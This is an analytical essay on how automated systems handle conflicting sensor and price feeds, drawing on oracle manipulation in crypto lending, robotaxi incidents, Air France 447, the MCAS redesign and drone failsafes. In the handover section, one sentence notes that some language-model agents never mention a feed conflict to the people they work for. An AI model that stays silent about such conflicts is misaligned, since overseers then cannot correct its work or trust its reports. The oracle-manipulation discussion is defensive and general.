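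Some traders alleged a coordinated attack, partly because Binance had announced a change to its pricing method that had not yet taken effect. No public investigation has established this, and panic selling on a single exchange could have had the same effect. In either case, a price taken from several exchanges, or one that also accounted for Ethena's redemptions, would have prevented many of the liquidations.

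Assuming that such a token is always worth a dollar creates the opposite risk. Aave's lending program valued USDe at the same price as another dollar token, so Binance's price did not trigger liquidations there. But when the dollar token TerraUSD lost nearly all its value in May 2022, a program that fixed its price at a dollar would have kept lending against it. The price feed for its companion token, LUNA, stopped updating during the collapse, which also caused losses.

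### Bets that depend on a measurement

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, face the same problem whenever a single measurement decides who gets paid. Some now take bets on wildfires and extreme weather (Paddison, 2026, *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*). A person can cause a wildfire, so a correct report of one doesn't rule out interference. In July 2026 France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) attributes the order to integrity concerns.

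To make manipulation harder, Polymarket has since started using a time-weighted average price to settle bets on the prices of seven cryptocurrencies, according to Carter (2026) in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*.

### Signs that separate manipulation from a real price move

Qin and colleagues think it is hard to draw a firm line between malicious and legitimate flash loans, but they suggest two signs of an attack. The attacker profits from a distortion created within the same transaction, and the profit comes from other participants' losses. The first sign is more specific, because someone who buys a token and immediately borrows against its higher price stands to gain if that price is false. The second is of limited use on its own, because ordinary traders also profit at one another's expense, and the losses may become clear only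 after the money has gone.

The three best-documented cases in this section show how far each sign can help.

| Sign | bZx, 2020 | Mango, 2022 | USDe on Binance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other markets did not follow | Yes | No, all three markets behind the oracle rose | Yes |
| One trader moved the price and borrowed against it | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| The price broke away from a known reference | Yes, a dollar | No such reference | Yes, a dollar |

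If a token's price moves on some exchanges but not others, the price that moved is probably a poor guide to the token's value, whatever the cause. Real news about a token normally affects its price everywhere, because arbitrage links the exchanges. But manipulation may not cause a visible price difference when a token trades mainly on the exchanges that supply the oracle, as MNGO did. Prices can also diverge without manipulation, for example if an exchange stops withdrawals and traders can no longer move tokens to where they are worth more.

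The link between moving a price and borrowing against it is better evidence of intent, but it is harder to detect because one person can use several accounts. A lending contract cannot inspect the earlier steps of the transaction that calls it, but it can compare the current price with one recorded before the transaction began. This would reveal a jump like the one at bZx, though not who caused it. For slower cases like Mango, an outside monitor can look for a large new position in a token, heavy buying of the same token and a sudden rise in borrowing against it.

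The size of a price change is much weaker evidence. Cryptoasset prices often move sharply for real reasons, and a program that dismissed every extreme price would also have dismissed the collapse of TerraUSD. Comparing the change with the amount of trading behind it is more useful. If a few million dollars of purchases triple the price, the new price is a poor guide to what a $100 million holding would fetch. A quick return to the old price gives an investigator good evidence of manipulation, but it usually comes too late to help the lender.

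Several weak signs of manipulation can be convincing together if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A price rise that does not appear in other markets is suspicious, and far more so if heavy borrowing against the token follows within the hour. But a manipulator who knows which signs an agent checks for will try to avoid producing them.

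## Halting and handing over control

An agent can halt once it notices that its feeds disagree, without working out which one is right or whether anyone has manipulated one. In the tank example, closing the valve prevents a spill whichever gauges are right, and it gives an operator time to check. The rule is also simple enough to test thoroughly. It works well when the system has a safe state and somebody will come to sort out the problem. Several accidents show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

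### A refinery that shut itself down

Many industrial plants have a safe state and a second set of controllers, called a safety instrumented system, to put the plant into it. The system shuts the process down if, for example, a pressure rises too high, and its controllers contain redundant processors that check one another.

In August 2017 some of these controllers shut down a process at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. According to the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017), they did so because the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how the shutdown led the owner to investigate and find Triton, malware that someone had used to try to reprogram the controllers.

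The shutdown worked without anyone having to recognise an attack. Once the safety controllers' code was in doubt, the refinery no longer had reliable protection, so stopping was right whether the cause was an intruder or a faulty memory chip.

This protection occasionally causes a needless shutdown. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that stopped when one of its three safety controllers failed, although two-out-of-three voting should tolerate a single failure. The voting works only while the controllers stay synchronised and communicate reliably. Otherwise, the system shuts the turbine down rather than risk running it unsafely.

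Needless trips can still be rare. Invensys' *Reliability / Availability Study for the Tricon V10 PLC* (2007) covers a safety controller from the same product family as those at the refinery. It estimates that a controller tested yearly would average 310 years between needless trips, so a site with 30 of them would have one about every ten years. This estimate comes from the manufacturer's model rather than a count of real trips.

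### A price feed that stopped while the lenders carried on

Halting one part of a system can do harm if the other parts carry on. On 12 May 2022, as TerraUSD and its companion token LUNA collapsed, the price oracle Chainlink suspended its LUNA feed. Chainlink said extreme volatility had triggered a circuit breaker, a minimum value built into the feed, according to AMBCrypto's *Chainlink*. The feed's last price was $0.107, and the lending program Venus kept using that figure while LUNA continued to fall.

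When LUNA reached about $0.01, Venus was valuing it at more than ten times its market price. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, Venus said two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. The deposit was worth about $24.6 million at the frozen price, more than enough to cover the loans, but only $2.3 million at the market price.

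According to a timeline Venus Protocol later published, Chainlink suspended the feed at about 09:20 UTC. The Venus team noticed four hours later and paused the whole program at about 15:15. By then the shortfall was about $14.2 million, according to Venus's initial tally.

A smaller lender, Blizz Finance, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Its team tried to stop the program, but a timelock, a built-in delay before changes take effect, prevented them from doing so in time (crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco*). Timelocks stop a program's managers from suddenly changing the rules on its users, but in this case the delay protected the attackers. Blizz had no reserve fund and said it did not intend to reopen.

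Chainlink's halt was defensible, because the price had left the range the feed could report. But a program that reads only the latest number cannot distinguish a suspended feed from a steady price. If Venus had refused any price more than an hour old, it would have stopped lending against LUNA by about 10:20, three hours before its team noticed the problem.

Venus's eventual halt was also broader than necessary, because the team closed every market as the fastest option. Afterwards it promised automatic alerts, a fallback feed and a way to pause a single market. When a different oracle failed in December 2023, Venus paused three separate markets and lost $274,000 (ForkLog's *Venus suffers $274,000 loss from Binance oracle outage*). According to the security company OpenZeppelin, Venus's newer design takes prices from several oracles and checks whether they are trustworthy before using them.

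### Cruise: two ways to stop

A self-driving car can stop almost anywhere, but it may have to choose between braking on the spot and pulling over first. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi made the wrong choice. A human driver in the next lane had hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it hit them too. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator.

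| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian, and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
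| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet |

Cruise's software chose its response partly by which part of the car was hit. A frontal impact in this collision would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to pull over into the outermost lane. Just before the collision, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out to one side. The software therefore recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept that spot as a place to stop.

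Halting avoids the question of which feed to trust only if there is just one way to halt. If there is more than one, the software needs data from its feeds to choose, and those feeds may be the ones that have failed.

Other feeds contained signs of what had happened. A camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and both the anti-lock brakes and traction control had activated. After a more elaborate diagnosis had failed, a much cruder comparison finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction without determining its cause. This took four seconds from the moment the car started moving again.

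Exponent found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, since it would have had to start braking the moment they landed in its lane. The dragging was avoidable, because an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise recalled the software the following month. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

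### Waymo: hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars from Waymo, another robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment, when it had less need to handle many at once.

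The precaution worked for the first few hours, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5pm, requests came in faster than usual and answers took longer, which left some cars stopped at intersections. At 5:46pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026)). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later.

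The company and the city emphasise different figures. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, which roughly matches the other 4%. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire.

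Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary traffic, and the city's account wrongly treats the roughly 1,500 stops as that many stalled cars. Even a car that eventually drove on, though, may have blocked a road for two minutes or an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Remote help works when few cars need it at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose ten of them are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. Waits are short if cars send 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes.

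The power cut was a common cause, like ice on two sensors. It made many cars uncertain at once, and all of them depended on the same group of people. City dispatchers had to wait too; they called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Bryant Walker Smith noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

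To deal with power cuts, Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as having no power so that its cars ask less often. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service again in November 2026, after several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

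### Air France 447: handing over an aircraft

An agent that hands over control also halts, because it stops doing the task, even though the task continues. Handing over helps only if the person taking over can do better. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. Its airspeed readings became inconsistent. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system reacted as designed. It rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

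The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots had to take over. The BEA reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders. The speed on the left display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. One copilot took the controls and raised the nose to 11°, compared with about 2.5° in cruise. After 11 seconds the other said they had lost the speeds, then read out the warning messages "in a disorganized manner".

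The left display was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot kept raising the nose. When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

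One of the feeds became misleading again during the fall. Soon after the captain returned, all the recorded airspeeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, though the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was right, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. The crew could easily have concluded from this that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The original fault did not require a drastic response, because an aircraft in steady cruise will roughly keep its speed for half a minute if nobody changes its thrust or the angle of its nose. The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Neither copilot had trained for flying by hand at high altitude with doubtful airspeed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Autopilots make this kind of gap more likely because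 they leave pilots with little practice at flying by hand in cruise.

### What the person taking over needs

A useful handover gives the person enough information to act before they have worked out what went wrong.

- It shows which feeds disagree, with their actual readings. On Lufthansa 1829 it was the actual readings that pointed to the frozen sensors, and on Lion Air 610 the disagreement alert was inactive.

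- It states what the agent has stopped doing and what it still does. The messages on Air France 447 did cover this. The copilot who read them out mentioned the loss of automatic thrust and the change of mode.

- It recommends a safe holding action for the first minute. For an aircraft in cruise, this could be a nose angle and thrust setting to maintain. A tank controller would close the valve itself before calling anyone.

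- It estimates how long the person has. An operator who learns that the tank may overflow in five minutes will respond differently from one who learns only that gauge C has a fault.

- It confirms that someone has taken over. On Air France 447, the second copilot took control without announcing it, and the first took it back almost immediately, also without a word. A language-model agent that messages a user who is asleep has stopped work without handing it to anyone, though some agents never mention the conflict at all.

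The person also needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking from the Cruise car's speed takes just over another second. The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the impact, so alerting a human then would have been useless. On Air France 447, the crew had less than a minute before the stall warning became continuous. A prepared crew could have used that time, but it was too short for a startled crew without the right training.

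Handovers can go well when people have more time. Pilots regained control of both Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, and the Lufthansa crew had almost an hour to find the cause. An agent that notices a problem developing should therefore warn people before it has to give up control. If it can't warn them in time, it needs a response of its own that lasts at least until a person is ready to take over.

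### Were these just badly designed halts?

A defender of halting could reply that none of these cases counts against the idea itself. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. More remote assistants, or an earlier decision to suspend the service, could have prevented much of the trouble. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote help.

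The reply is strongest for the lending programs. They could have waited fairly safely by making no new loans against LUNA, and their designers could have specified this safe state in advance. The losses occurred because the halt was late and incomplete. But a long pause would have become risky if it had also stopped the programs from liquidating loans as the collateral lost value.

The reply only partly holds for cars. Cruise could have made its car stay put after hitting a person, and its recall addressed that. But Cruise had created the pull-over manoeuvre because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, so always stopping in place would cause different accidents. At a dark intersection, a stopped car may be safe for its passengers but hold up an ambulance. Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on the road and on how many other cars have stopped, and a single car may not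 be able to detect either.

The case for halting is weakest for Air France 447. Better training and clearer information might well have saved the aircraft, but no design could have let it stop in mid-air. Disconnecting the autopilot passed the unresolved airspeed problem to people who had less time to understand it and no better data. Designers of a system that cannot stop have to provide a way for it to keep going while its feeds disagree.

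### Halts that an attacker can force

If an agent halts whenever its feeds disagree, anyone who can corrupt one feed can stop it. When a single outlier is enough to trigger a halt, adding feeds makes both attacks and accidental halts easier to trigger. If each of ten feeds independently looks wrong 1% of the time, at least one looks wrong nearly 10% of the time. With two-out-of-three voting, no single feed can stop the agent, but the agent misses more dangers.

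The intruder at the Saudi refinery does not seem to have wanted a shutdown, according to FireEye researchers quoted by TechTarget. They noted that the intruder could have caused one deliberately but instead repeatedly tried to install working code. The shutdown hurt the intruder by exposing the malware, but the same safety response would have helped an attacker who wanted to stop production.

Some people may gain from a halt without damaging anything. If a lending program suspends liquidations whenever its price feeds disagree, a borrower who is about to be liquidated has a reason to want them to disagree.

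Repeated halts can also tempt operators to bypass the system, which would leave the original danger in place. It is better to limit the reach of each halt, for instance by closing one market rather than all of them. Each unexplained halt should also be investigated, as at the refinery, and the designers should settle in advance who may restart the system and what evidence they need. If the system can restart as soon as the feeds agree again, whoever controls the corrupted feed also decides when it restarts.

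## Acting conservatively while feeds disagree

An agent that cannot safely stop may still be able to continue at lower risk. In the tank example, the controller could cut the inflow from 1 percentage point a minute to 0.2. If gauge C is right and the tank is 95% full, the operator has 25 minutes before it overflows instead of five. If A and B are right, the tank takes 100 minutes to reach 90% instead of 20.

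The trickle will still overflow the tank if nobody intervenes. Limiting the rate of an action gives people more time to respond, but bounding the harm requires a limit on the total. The controller could let in 3 more percentage points and then close the valve, so the level would end at 98% at most. The original MCAS had no such limit, so its repeated stabiliser movements could add up.

Another option is to hold the last good value while the feeds disagree. This works for quantities that change slowly, but it needs a deadline. If the controller holds a level of 70% while the tank fills at the normal rate, the held value is 10 points too low after ten minutes. Adding the expected inflow to the held value works better if the tank isn't leaking. The designers must also decide what happens at the deadline. On Qantas 72, the computers held a good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted a bad one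 without checking it.

### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing's rewritten MCAS combines several of these methods. The FAA (2020) describes it in the review that ended the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding. Each flight control computer now receives the angle of attack from both sensors and follows these rules:

1. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time, the computer switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. It also switches off a related function called Speed Trim and turns on a warning light.
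2. If the readings are closer than that, the computer takes the middle one of three numbers, which are the two readings and its own previous result.
3. MCAS may push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold, and by no more than 2.5° of stabiliser movement. It cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.
4. If repeated activations still add up, the computer switches MCAS off before the stabiliser has moved too far for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

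Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The sensor readings on Lion Air 610 differed by about 21°, so the first rule would have disabled MCAS.

The second rule deals with a sensor that oscillates too little to break the first. Suppose one sensor reads a steady 3° while the other swings between 1° and 6°. If the previous result was 3°, the middle of the two readings and the previous result is 3° every time, whereas an average of the two readings would swing between 2° and 4.5°. The result always lies between the two current readings, so if either sensor is right, the error cannot exceed the gap between them.

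MCAS can still act on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure could cause only one capped movement. If ice or a maintenance error affected both sensors, the failures would not be independent, but the cap would still apply. It would also apply if both sensors were wrong by the same amount, which the comparison cannot detect.

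Switching MCAS off does little harm because the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing added it to make the control column feel heavy enough in steep turns and near a stall, which are rare in normal service. Most functions are harder to give up. For example, disabling the stall protections on an Airbus removes a safeguard the pilots may need in an emergency.

The pilots also get the AOA DISAGREE message, which no longer requires an optional display but still appears only when the sensors differ by more than 10°. If the sensors settled 7° apart, MCAS would switch off and its warning light would come on, but the pilots would not get the message identifying the cause.

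### Finding the bad sensor

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Europe's regulator, EASA, asked Boeing to consider adding a third, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing decided against it because the 737's older architecture would have made the work extensive, and EASA accepted an alternative that checks each sensor's behaviour.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes this enhanced angle-of-attack system. Five software monitors check whether each sensor's vane moves as it should. At liftoff, for example, the vane should briefly swing to a high value, then return to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. After a bird strike, it may jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that heats it. If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an AOA FAIL message that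 identifies the left or right vane. They also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column and which activated falsely in both MAX accidents.

The system's monitors run on existing hardware and check the same two vanes. They can detect that a vane is behaving oddly, which a vote between two sensors cannot do, but they don't take a separate measurement of the angle. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, therefore somewhat overstates what they add by calling the system a third source of angle-of-attack data.

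Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in the records. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if the engineers used the same failures to design the monitors. The monitors also caught the simulated failures that test pilots inserted during flights.

US law ties the fleet's deadlines to the approval of the 737-10, the largest MAX (FAA, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, 2025). The FAA certified that model, with the new system, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). From October 2027 it may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the system or an equivalent, and from October 2029 nobody may operate one without it. Boeing must pay for the changes (FAA, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing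 737 MAX Aircraft*). Until an aircraft is retrofitted, it relies on comparing its two sensors.

### An hour to notice a false price

MakerDAO, a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain, protects itself by waiting before it uses new prices. Its customers lock up collateral in accounts called vaults and borrow Dai, a token designed to be worth one dollar. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* describes a contract that stores two prices for each type of collateral, the current one and the next one. Once an hour, anyone can trigger an update, which makes the next price the current one and reads a new next price from the oracle.

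A false price therefore normally waits an hour before it can affect any loan. During that time, authorized people can block further updates, erase both prices or shut the whole program down. The delay helps only if someone is watching. At Venus, the team took four hours to notice that its LUNA price had frozen, so a one-hour delay would have ended before they could act.

The one-hour delay isn't guaranteed either, because the contract permits an update whenever the clock passes the hour, even if the last update came late. If network congestion held up the 10:00 update until 10:50, a false price read then could take effect at 11:00, only ten minutes later. MakerDAO accepted this so that its watchers would know exactly when to check. MakerDAO has since become Sky, and Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)* still describes the delay.

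### What late prices cost in March 2020

On 12 March 2020 the price of ether fell from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that so many people tried to use Ethereum at once that MakerDAO's oracle could not post its updates. At one point the oracle showed $166 when the market price was about $130.

MakerDAO required collateral worth at least 150% of a loan. A vault exactly at that minimum on the reported price really had

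150% × 130 ÷ 166 ≈ 117%

That was still enough to repay the debt and the 13% penalty for liquidation, but almost all of the safety margin had gone.

The late prices gave some borrowers time to repay or add collateral. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts this as a benefit, along with the extra time for bidders to find money. But the delay hurt other borrowers, because the reported price dropped by more than 20% in one step when the update arrived. Some used programs that would add collateral automatically if the price fell to a chosen level, but the price skipped past that level to one low enough to trigger liquidation.

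MakerDAO liquidated about 1,200 vaults in 4,447 auctions. Only four bidders were active. One had technical problems, another ran out of Dai, and the other two won many auctions with bids of almost nothing, obtaining more than $8 million in ether. Some borrowers lost all their collateral, and MakerDAO ended up about 5.4 million Dai short. Glassnode had earlier estimated the shortfall at $4.5 million.

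It is hard to say how much of this the deliberate delay caused, because congestion also held up both the oracle and the bids, and the auctions would have attracted few bidders even with perfect prices. But a delay turns a steady fall in price into a series of steps, and each step can push many loans into liquidation at once. Anyone who delays a price should check that the rest of the system can handle the resulting backlog.

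Reflexer's *Dampened Security Module* describes a variation that delays prices and also limits how far they can move in one update. The limit makes each price change smaller, but the reported price takes longer to catch up. With a limit of 10% an hour, it would take six updates to follow a fall as large as the one on 12 March.

### Limits on how much a program lends

Lending programs also limit their losses with caps, which apply whether or not anyone has noticed a bad price. A supply cap limits how much of a token customers can deposit, and a borrowing cap limits how much they can borrow. Aave, one of the largest lending programs, uses both.

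Suppose a program accepts at most 1 million units of a $1 token as collateral and lends up to half the collateral's value. At the true price, it lends at most $500,000 against the token. If someone pushes the price up to $10, it would lend up to $5 million against tokens worth $1 million, and could lose about $4 million. Because this supply cap is set in tokens, the possible loss grows with the false price. A debt ceiling set in dollars, such as $500,000, would limit lending against the token to that amount at any price. Aave applies such ceilings to some riskier tokens.

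Caps can hurt honest customers in a crash. If deposits have already reached the supply cap, a borrower close to liquidation cannot add more of the same token and has to repay part of the loan instead. A cap that was prudent when a token traded heavily may also be far too high once most of its buyers have left.

### Which reading is the cautious one?

When feeds disagree, an agent can assume that the less favourable reading is true. For the tank, this means acting on the highest gauge reading, because a spill is worse than a shortage. For a loan, which reading is less favourable depends on whom the program is meant to protect.

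The program can liquidate the loan of the borrower with 10 tokens and a $1,000 debt if the price falls below $125 a token. Suppose one oracle reports $150 and another $120. If the program acts on the lower price, which looks prudent to the lender, and the true price is $150, the borrower loses the collateral behind a sound loan. Acting on the higher price leaves the loan alone, and if the true price is $120, the lender still has $1,200 of collateral for a $1,000 debt, but the margin is shrinking.

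| Decision | If the price is too high | If the price is too low | Cautious price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend against the token | The program lends too much | The customer can borrow less | The lower one |
| Lend out the token itself | The customer must pledge more | The program accepts too little collateral | The higher one |
| Liquidate a loan | A bad loan stays open | A sound borrower loses collateral | Neither |

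The first two rows are easy because erring on one side only makes a loan smaller. With liquidation, a mistake in either direction harms someone. A program could refuse new loans based on the lower price and wait for both feeds to agree before liquidating, but the wait has to be short when the market is falling. In March 2020, MakerDAO liquidated some loans after the price of ether had recovered, because its oracle lagged behind the rise as much as it had the fall.

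The second version of Liquity, another lending program on Ethereum, uses different prices for different decisions. For tokens that represent ether, it calculates one price from the market and another from the amount of ether behind each token. It normally uses the lower of the two, which guards against someone pushing the market price up. But anyone can exchange Liquity's dollar token for a dollar's worth of a borrower's collateral, and a price that is too low would give away too much of it. Liquity therefore uses the higher price for these exchanges, provided the two are close. It still uses the lower price for liquidations, so borrowers bear the risk that it is too low.

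### Drones that lose their position

A drone can often switch to a flight mode that needs fewer feeds. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, estimate position by combining satellite navigation with data from accelerometers, a compass and other sensors. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres but the accelerometers have measured no sudden movement, at least one of those feeds is wrong.

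ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones scores how closely the sensors agree on position, velocity and compass heading. A score near 0 means close agreement. By default, the failsafe starts when two of the three scores stay above 0.8 for a second. A drone in a mode that depends on its position then begins to land, though the pilot can still steer it. The owner can instead set it to hold its altitude and leave the steering to the pilot. If the pilot is already flying by hand, the drone keeps flying but can't enter a mode that needs a position until the scores recover.

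PX4 acts when the estimated error in the drone's position exceeds a limit. If a pilot is available, a multi-rotor drone switches to a mode that holds altitude but not position. If not, it descends where it is. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the position estimate recovers, and descends if it doesn't.

Landing can be unsafe because a drone without a position drifts with the wind as it comes down. A drone descending from 50 metres at 1 metre per second could drift as far as 250 metres in a wind of 5 metres per second. That may be harmless over farmland but dangerous beside a motorway, and landing in a lake usually means losing the drone. Handing over to the pilot can also fail, as Air France 447 showed, because a pilot who always lets the drone hold its own position may have little practice flying without that help.

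### When to trust a feed again

Rejected feeds often recover, so a design also needs a rule for readmitting them. The simplest rule, which engineers call latching, is to keep a rejected feed out for the rest of the task. MCAS latches off until the end of the flight, which prevents an intermittent fault from switching it on and off. Latching suits functions that an agent can do without, but not feeds that it needs.

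An agent can wait until a feed has been reliable for some time before using it again. PX4 normally requires ten continuous seconds of good satellite data before using it. Zellic's *Oracle*, from a security review of a blockchain program, describes a price oracle that temporarily bans individual price suppliers. The right waiting period depends on the fault. Ten seconds may be enough for a drone that has flown under a bridge, but a loose cable can work for an hour and then fail again.

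Separate limits for rejecting and readmitting a feed stop an agent from repeatedly switching between the two. Suppose the tank controller ignores a gauge that differs from the predicted level by more than 5 points. If the difference hovers between 4.9 and 5.1, a controller with a single limit would reject and readmit the gauge every few seconds. It could instead readmit the gauge only when the difference has stayed below 2 points for ten minutes. The controller would then keep using a trusted gauge that differs by 3 points, but would not readmit a rejected gauge with the same difference.

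Sometimes an agent has to readmit a feed because its substitute has become worse. When ArduPilot ignores a satellite position that has jumped, it navigates by its other sensors, and their errors build up. Once the uncertainty reaches a set radius, 25 metres by default, ArduPilot resets its position to the satellite reading. A larger radius lets it ignore bigger glitches but also lets the drone stray further if the satellite position was correct.

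The first version of Liquity shows how such rules fit together. It lends against ether, takes its price from Chainlink and keeps a second oracle, Tellor, as a fallback. Its main rules are:

| Situation | Price Liquity uses |
|---|---|
| Chainlink has not updated for more than four hours, and Tellor works | Tellor's |
| Chainlink's price moves more than 50% in one update, and Tellor's is within 5% of it | Chainlink's |
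| Chainlink's price moves more than 50% in one update, and Tellor's differs by more than 5% | Tellor's |
| Liquity trusts neither oracle | The last good price |
| Both oracles work again, with prices within 5% of each other | Chainlink's |

A large price change is not enough for Liquity to reject Chainlink's price. If Tellor shows the same change, Liquity treats it as a real market move. This avoids ignoring a real crash, but it depends on how recent Tellor's price is. Liquity accepts Tellor prices up to four hours old, which is a long time in a crash. If Chainlink correctly reported a fall of more than half and Tellor's last price was three hours old, from before the fall, Liquity would reject the correct price and use Tellor's outdated one.

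Liquity readmits an oracle as soon as its price agrees with the other oracle's, so readmission depends on both oracles working. If Liquity had stopped trusting Chainlink and Tellor then shut down for good, Chainlink could not return even after a full recovery, because there would be nothing to compare it with. Liquity would keep using the last good price indefinitely. Nobody could correct this, because Liquity's designers deliberately gave no one the power to change the program. MakerDAO's managers can replace a failed oracle, but a careless or dishonest manager could also replace a working one.

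## Cross-checking against evidence the feeds cannot influence

An agent that has time to investigate can look for evidence about which feed is right, but that evidence is useful only if it would differ depending on the answer. In the tank example, either gauges A and B are right and the level is 70%, or C is right and the level is 95%. A fourth gauge on the same pipe as A and B would read about 70% if that is the true level, but also if sediment blocked the pipe when the level was 70%. Its reading would add to the majority without helping the controller decide which explanation is true.

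A calculation from the inflow since the last hand measurement is more useful, because sediment in the gauges' pipe can't affect it. It is an independent channel, meaning evidence that neither the disagreeing feeds nor whatever corrupted them can influence. Suppose the calculation points to the true level 95% of the time and to the wrong one 5% of the time. If it points to a level of 95%, it multiplies the odds in favour of C by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

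### Texas City: a tower that filled while its reading fell

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. For about three hours the operators pumped liquid in and let none out. Meanwhile, the transmitter's reading fell from 97% of its range to 79%. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, thought this was normal for a tower that was heating up.

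None of the other level instruments exposed the error. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did, and the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The transmitter's own high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators expected that, because they routinely filled the tower past the transmitter's range during startups.

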